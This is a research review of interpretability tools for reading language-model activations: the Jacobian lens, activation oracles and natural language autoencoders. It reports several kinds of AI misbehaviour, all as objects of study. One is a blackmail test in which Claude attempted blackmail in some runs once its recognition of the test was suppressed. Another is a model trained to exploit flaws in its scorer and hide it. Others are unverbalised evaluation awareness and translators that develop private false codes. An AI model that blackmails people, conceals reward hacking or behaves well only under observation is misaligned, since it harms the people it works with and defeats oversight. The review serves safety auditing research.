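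Counting the effect on later positions matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an interpretability researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains why with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model looks up facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it has read his name, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that counted only the next word did just slightly better than the logit lens. However, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the averaged Jacobian mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that it captures predictions of a few concepts over a short range.

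Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Of the three lenses, the J-lens ranked the concept highest on all six, and it still beat the other two when the researchers averaged over only ten prompts. It was also the worst at predicting the next token, but a lens that is very good at predicting the answer can hide the steps that lead to it.

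### Swapping one word for another

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave it as the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

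J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on the output, so we would expect them to affect an answer the model is about to give. More surprisingly, they also carry words the model isn't about to say. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message and asked about an implanted thought, the model reported lightning. It didn't mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the vector had made the word available without forcing the model to say it. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers.

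The same vectors also affect reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping its vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

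Swapping the animals took effect in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The researchers also asked several questions about the same concept, which addresses a weakness in the earlier experiment that replaced Texas with California. The new features in that experiment might have meant "California" or only promoted "Sacramento". When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, which is hard to explain unless the vector stands for China. The swaps gave the predicted answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries, but in fewer for months and animals, and in none of 48 for small numbers.

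A J-lens vector isn't the model's whole representation of a concept. To get a fuller one, the researchers averaged activations from prompts about the concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split the result in two. One part was the closest match they could build from a small number of J-lens vectors, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features. They call the set of all such combinations the *J-space*. The other part was everything left over. They repeated the swaps with each part:

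| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap counts as a success in the first column if the new item is among the model's top five words, and in the second if the new answer ranks first. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance for the chosen items and roughly 10 to 15% for the reasoning steps. The bottom row suggests that even the small effect of the rest came mostly from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

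### What survives without the J-space

If these vectors carry intermediate steps, removing them should damage reasoning more than fluency. At every position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but changed predictions on ordinary text much less.

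The pattern was similar across fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. It did far worse at summarising, translating and completing analogies, falling well below the ordinary Haiku 4.5. It kept more of its ability on maths problems if it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

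Another experiment shows the same fact taking two routes. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question:

| Request | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
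| Does the passage change language partway through? | yes | yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four cases, but only the first two answers depended on it. The experiment used just eight passages, though the result was nearly the same in each.

Line breaking also seems to bypass the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right column while no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. A curve of character counts like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be invisible to the lens until someone asks about the line's length.

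The same applies to a passage's spelling. When a passage used British spelling, Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "colour", but the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the lens unless the model was asked for it. So the absence of "British" from the lens would not rule out that feature 2117 means "British writer".

### Replications and doubts

The reviewer and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The lens worked for concepts in other languages and for words with typos. Swapping a chosen item had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable.

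The failure on the two-step questions was more interesting. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The reviewer suggests that the questions were too easy. The representation of "Paris" may be close to that of "France" plus a direction for "capital city", so changing "France" would change the answer even if the model never takes a separate step. The difference in depth is evidence against this explanation for Claude, and the reviewer accepts that Claude stores intermediate steps in something like the J-space.

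*Silent Dissent* (2026) used the J-lens on four open models that had dropped their own answer to agree with a majority. In all four, the concept behind the original answer still ranked above a control concept, by a factor of roughly 3 to 25. The J-lens did clearly better than the logit lens on two of the models, no better on the third, and slightly worse on the fourth. These results are stronger evidence that models keep readable intermediate concepts than that reading them always requires the Jacobian.

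The review is more sceptical of experiments where the model writes at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive and never tried to in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason the model hadn't attempted blackmail before. But removing a vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may reason differently afterwards, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of writing about it.

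### Whether the model's signs are conventional

Decipherers can assume that signs follow shared conventions because scribes had to read one another's tablets. A model's residual stream is similar in that many parts of the model write to it and many others read from it.

The review suggests how training could produce a shared convention among the parts of a model. Any direction could represent "basketball", as long as every part that writes or reads the concept uses the same one. Training on a single prompt may strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction, but over many prompts these tend to cancel out, while the direction that leads towards the word "basketball" keeps being reinforced. This conjecture would explain why a model's working concepts line up with its vocabulary.

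Structural evidence suggests that many parts of Claude use the J-space. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplify the output directions of individual neurons. Some of this is true by definition, since a J-lens vector is a direction that later layers respond to. The definition less easily explains the evidence that neurons also write to the J-space. Their output weights tend to resemble the sparse autoencoder features closest to it, especially in the later middle layers.

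Attention heads pass J-lens vectors from one position to another. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in these layers that best copied these vectors. This lowered the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

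This is close to a convention, with many writers and readers sharing a form that could have been different. The signs are made to be understood only in the sense that training favours directions that other parts of the model can use. The paper likens the arrangement to a "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access in humans, a comparison that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

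However, the condition holds for only a small part of what the model represents. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at one position, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Only about 15% of sparse autoencoder features line up with the J-space even in the layer where the most do, excluding those that simply produce the next word. Features outside it include one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. If only one part of the model writes such a feature and only one other part reads it, the feature doesn't need a shared form, and an interpreter can't work out its meaning from other uses.

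The convention may not hold consistently even inside the J-space, since the swaps never worked for small numbers. The researchers don't know whether Sonnet 4.5 handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a form that doesn't match the number words.

### Early layers and longer words

The lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues report that in Sonnet 4.5 it is useful from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Past that range, it mostly shows the next token. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to read them.

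One experiment suggests that the model's processing does change near the start of this range. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and measured, without using the lens, which country the activation was closer to. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. This shows that the model settles on an interpretation around that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty.

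The vocabulary is a more obvious limit, because a concept that takes several tokens to write has no J-lens vector of its own. When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share their first token. It also notes that adding or averaging the vectors for the parts doesn't help, since "hole black" would get the same vector as "black hole".

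Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues partly solved this by making vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged activations at the end of passages where that word would naturally come next, then adjusted the average to make it more distinct from those of other words. These vectors picked out "blackmail" where the J-lens had found only "black". But someone has to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, this method sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps. The researchers also trained models to propose whole phrases, which takes far more computation.

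A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a question about a spider's legs or from a story about eight spiders. The vectors for words and roles that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models contain the kind of information that the list lacks.

### Concepts without a word

The concepts the lens can find also depend on the language of the model's vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. In the review's replication, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does this mean?" on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. The researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens and gave it the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen had recognised the pun without steering, but now it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The researchers chose this example by hand and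 call the result preliminary. They suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies have the same concept, but that the lens would miss it because English has no single token for it.

A model may also have concepts that no human language has a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words to understand AI, for human concepts they want to teach a model and for concepts they need to learn from it. As a demonstration, they taught a model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers, but people already understood those properties. To name one of the model's own concepts, someone would first have to notice it and then learn when the word applies. The J-lens sometimes produces lists of words that make no sense to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who can't tell whether such a list is noise or reflects a concept they don't recognise.

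## Translating activations into sentences

Because a list of words doesn't show how concepts are related, several groups have trained language models to describe activations in whole sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read, but each sentence contains several claims, which are harder to check than to produce.

### Matching the beliefs that messages produce

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of small networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. The vectors might give the cars' coordinates, or just signal when a car enters the junction. To find out, the researchers translated the vectors into phrases that people had typed while playing the same game.

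One could match each vector z with the phrase z′ that people use most often in the same situations, which means maximising p(z′ | z). But people may say something common and uninformative in those situations. Andreas and colleagues instead count two messages as equivalent if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation x. Leaving out what the listener can see for itself, those beliefs are

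p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′)

and the best translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch:

mismatch = Σ p(x | z) ln [p(x | z) / p(x | z′)]

Suppose a car is at the junction 10% of the time and sends a certain vector only then. People at the junction type "ok" 60% of the time and "crossing now" 40% of the time. Elsewhere they type "ok" just as often but never "crossing now". Matching by co-occurrence would translate the vector as "ok", because that is the more common message at the junction. But a listener who receives "ok" still thinks there is a 10% chance that the car is at the junction, whereas the vector makes it certain, so the mismatch is ln 10, or about 2.3. The mismatch for "crossing now" is zero because that message also makes it certain that the car is at the junction.

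The researchers tested the translations by having a simulated human listener use them to guess which of two situations a car was in. The listener was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 45% with co-occurrence, and 50% with random phrases. Even with messages from human players, it was right only 77% of the time.

Andreas and colleagues also considered defining a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do. Suppose the speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's has only "few sides" and "many sides". The speaker describes a hexagon, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. If the hexagon is large, the other many-sided shape is small and the only few-sided shape is large, then "few sides" guarantees the right lever, even though it is false of the hexagon. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand the network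 as well as cooperate with it, so they defined meaning by the beliefs a message gives the listener. They also proved that, under this definition, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the average mismatch in beliefs is at most D.

Their method needs a list of possible situations and their probabilities. Such a list exists for a driving game, but nobody can write one for everything a language model might represent.

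### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. Someone might give it an activation and ask what language the input text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. The researchers know the correct answers to the training questions because they know which text produced each activation.

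This makes the oracles hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. It would then score well without revealing anything about how the model had interpreted the text. Many answers are also vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present, so a missing mention doesn't show that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies this failure.

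A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle's answer may be only a guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer unprompted descriptions. It also reports that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10%.

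### Natural language autoencoders

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026 resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with an English description in place of the list of features. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce h again. Its attempt is ĥ, and training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as

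variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore begin by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then train both copies on these summaries. This warm start typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

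In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its original style. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied.

Andreas and colleagues had suggested that any pair of networks like this could be seen as playing a communication game. Here the reconstructor is the listener, but it only has to recover a vector, so it doesn't have to represent anything else correctly.

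### A mouse instead of a rabbit

To test whether the descriptions relate to the model's behavior, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote its second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two results, and added it to the model's activation.

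With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The push might also have just made the word "mouse" more likely.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention any number, so it must have changed something the choice depends on. The setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear when they tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

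The most useful result came from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to represent the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The activation translator had no part in producing that data, so the examples are good independent support for the diagnosis.

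### How often the descriptions are true

Researchers can easily check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. One description of a passage on Korean historical records had the right subject but included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several nearby positions.

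The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning, even though false claims shouldn't help the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. He took 1,517 claims from the descriptions written by a published verbaliser for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, and replaced each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test misses some. Still, rephrasing the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction score, while masking their content words made it collapse, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

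### A translator that started from false descriptions

If the score depends so little on details, the details may come from Claude's summaries. Another group tested this in 2026 by changing those summaries. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen 2.5 7B with 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number.

They began by adding a harmless sentence to the end of every summary, the Roman senator Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbaliser added the sentence to every description. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared completely. A description has limited space, and a sentence that is always the same can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another.

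The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. For example, Claude compared a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to remove, but mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither did so fondly. So reinforcement learning can remove an opinion Claude has added, at least if the opinion takes up space and carries no information.

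In the main experiment, they asked Claude to make every statement about the text false. An advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, became a text about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each verbaliser made about 1,000 new texts:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
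| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The translator that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Reinforcement learning made that translator's claims slightly more accurate but made the normal translator's claims less accurate.

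The false summaries still contained some true information, which may explain part of this result. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. A translator trained on only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67. False statements can also be informative if they vary with the text in a regular way. For example, if summaries always mention "Portuguese fishing villages" when the text is about Latin American crafts, a reader who learns this pattern can infer the real subject.

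These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. The claims made by the translator for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate than even those of the normal translator here, so the problem may be less serious in larger models. But the Opus 4.6 translator had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Rival translations with the same score

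We can see why reconstruction doesn't favour true descriptions by considering a perfect liar. Let V be a verbaliser, R its reconstructor, and S any reversible way of exchanging sentences, such as swapping "dogs" and "cats" everywhere. Now build a new pair:

V′(h) = S(V(h))

R′(text) = R(S⁻¹(text))

The new verbaliser calls every dog a cat, and the new reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. Therefore

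R′(V′(h)) = R(S⁻¹(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Both pairs produce exactly the same reconstructions, so their reconstruction error is the same. The warm start and the penalty on changes of style may still favour one pair over the other.

This closely resembles Quine's rival translations, except that here the reconstructor makes the adjustments that keep an odd reading consistent. Anyone who reads the text can also see whether it is about dogs, whereas Quine thought no evidence could settle which translation was right. Claims about what the model is thinking or trying to do are harder to check, because there is no text to consult.

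Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose a description says that a state responds to apologetic words and that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The second claim explains what the state is for, but training rewards it only if its wording happens to move the reconstruction closer to that vector. A false explanation with a similar effect would get the same reward.

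Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, interpreted his results in much the same way. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this to show mostly that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the words and not in their spelling or order. But these tests wouldn't detect descriptions that are consistently false, because a wrong word such as "cat" is still wrong when translated into French.

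Dingeto trained verbalisers on short artificial stories and market scenes whose facts he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false statements that the reconstruction depended on. He then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen that verbaliser's output. For the facts that carried private codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Linguists can rely on convention because a language has many users, but a verbaliser with a single reader has no such pressure to use words conventionally. Dingeto's swap in effect adds a second reader.

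### Whether a model believes it is being tested

Results from invented scenarios, such as Anthropic's test of whether a model will blackmail an engineer, are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one run of that test, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

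To produce these figures, the researchers described the activations at 50 random positions in each response and had a grader check the descriptions for references to being evaluated. They counted a response as aware if the grader flagged even one position, which makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If the verbaliser and grader wrongly flag one position in a thousand, they will wrongly flag a response about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

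Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They did this in three ways:

- **Comparing tests with real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said that it was being tested. In real coding sessions it flagged 2 of 50.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from the difference between a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
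- **Making tests more realistic.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though some of the falls were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that represented the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and against the rewriting, since both change the prompt's style. It is weaker against the steering experiment, where the direction came from an explicit statement about testing, but that experiment could show only that the verbaliser recognises the idea of a test.

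The difference matters because a model can represent the concept of a test without believing it is being tested. Chalmers makes the general point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know which, we still need to know the model's attitude to it, which could be a goal, a judgement or a mere supposition. A verbaliser produces whole sentences, unlike a sparse autoencoder, but these still may not show the model's attitude. Both of the real coding sessions that the measure flagged turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, so the model had reason to represent the concept even if it didn't believe it was being tested.

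Chalmers suggests judging attitudes partly by how the system uses a state. On this view, a state is a belief that the scenario is a test only if it guides the model's behaviour as such a belief would. In the blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens, removing words like "fake" led to some attempts at blackmail, which is imperfect evidence of this kind. Chalmers also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. If "believes" means only this, the claim about Claude is much easier to defend, but also more modest than the announcement's talk of reading Claude's thoughts.

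The technical paper claims only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief, not that a score of 20% means the model is 20% confident. On the blackmail test, the score was even lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, apparently because checking 50 positions can easily miss one short passage in a long response. The researchers don't just ask the model afterwards because a direct question might prompt it to put together clues it hadn't used before, and a deceptive model might lie.

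### Confirmation from outside the translation

Ventris could test his sound values on a tablet he had not used to choose them. An equivalent test for evaluation awareness needs a model whose beliefs researchers can know in some other way. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to build one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from activations at earlier positions.

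None of the methods could do so reliably. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a response with the sign above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four datasets, the best probe had a median score of 0.661, the best version of the Jacobian lens 0.717 and the best activation oracle 0.632. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of several versions. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders.

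The meaning of the sign is also uncertain. When the system prompt included a statement that the model was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in under 1% of answers, so it depends on the idea of an evaluation. Without such a statement, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test, and slightly less common where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. The sign may therefore mean "this looks like an exam question". If so, researchers were partly using the methods to look for the wrong thing.

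Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Qwen3 8B on questions with known answers. They gave it blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from the verbaliser's descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but couldn't report when asked.

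The descriptions were less good at explaining why the model had done something. In another test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge decided from the description whether the hint had caused the error. Rerunning the question without the hint showed whether the judge was right. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor a better design improved the judge's accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, no amount of training will make such explanations reliable.

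Rewarding true claims directly is more promising for descriptions of the text. A short final stage of training with a judge that rewarded verifiable truths and penalised falsehoods made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout a long run made them vague. The method can't reward true claims about the model's goals or beliefs, because the judge can't verify them.

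Researchers can get around this by giving a model a secret goal themselves, so that they know the right answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit what the model thought were flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reported that automated auditors without access to the training data identified this motive 12% to 15% of the time when they could use the descriptions, compared with less than 3% when they couldn't.

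A model in ordinary use has no planted answer to check a description against. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose reporting a description's claims about what a state is separately from its claims about what the state does, and treating the second kind as hypotheses until they pass a test. The reconstructor makes such a test fairly easy. An auditor could change "this is a safety test" to "this is a real company" in a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part of the description. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it now treats the engineer's secret as it would in a real company. The auditor would need to predict the change in behavior before steering, and to check that the steering hadn't worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally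 use.
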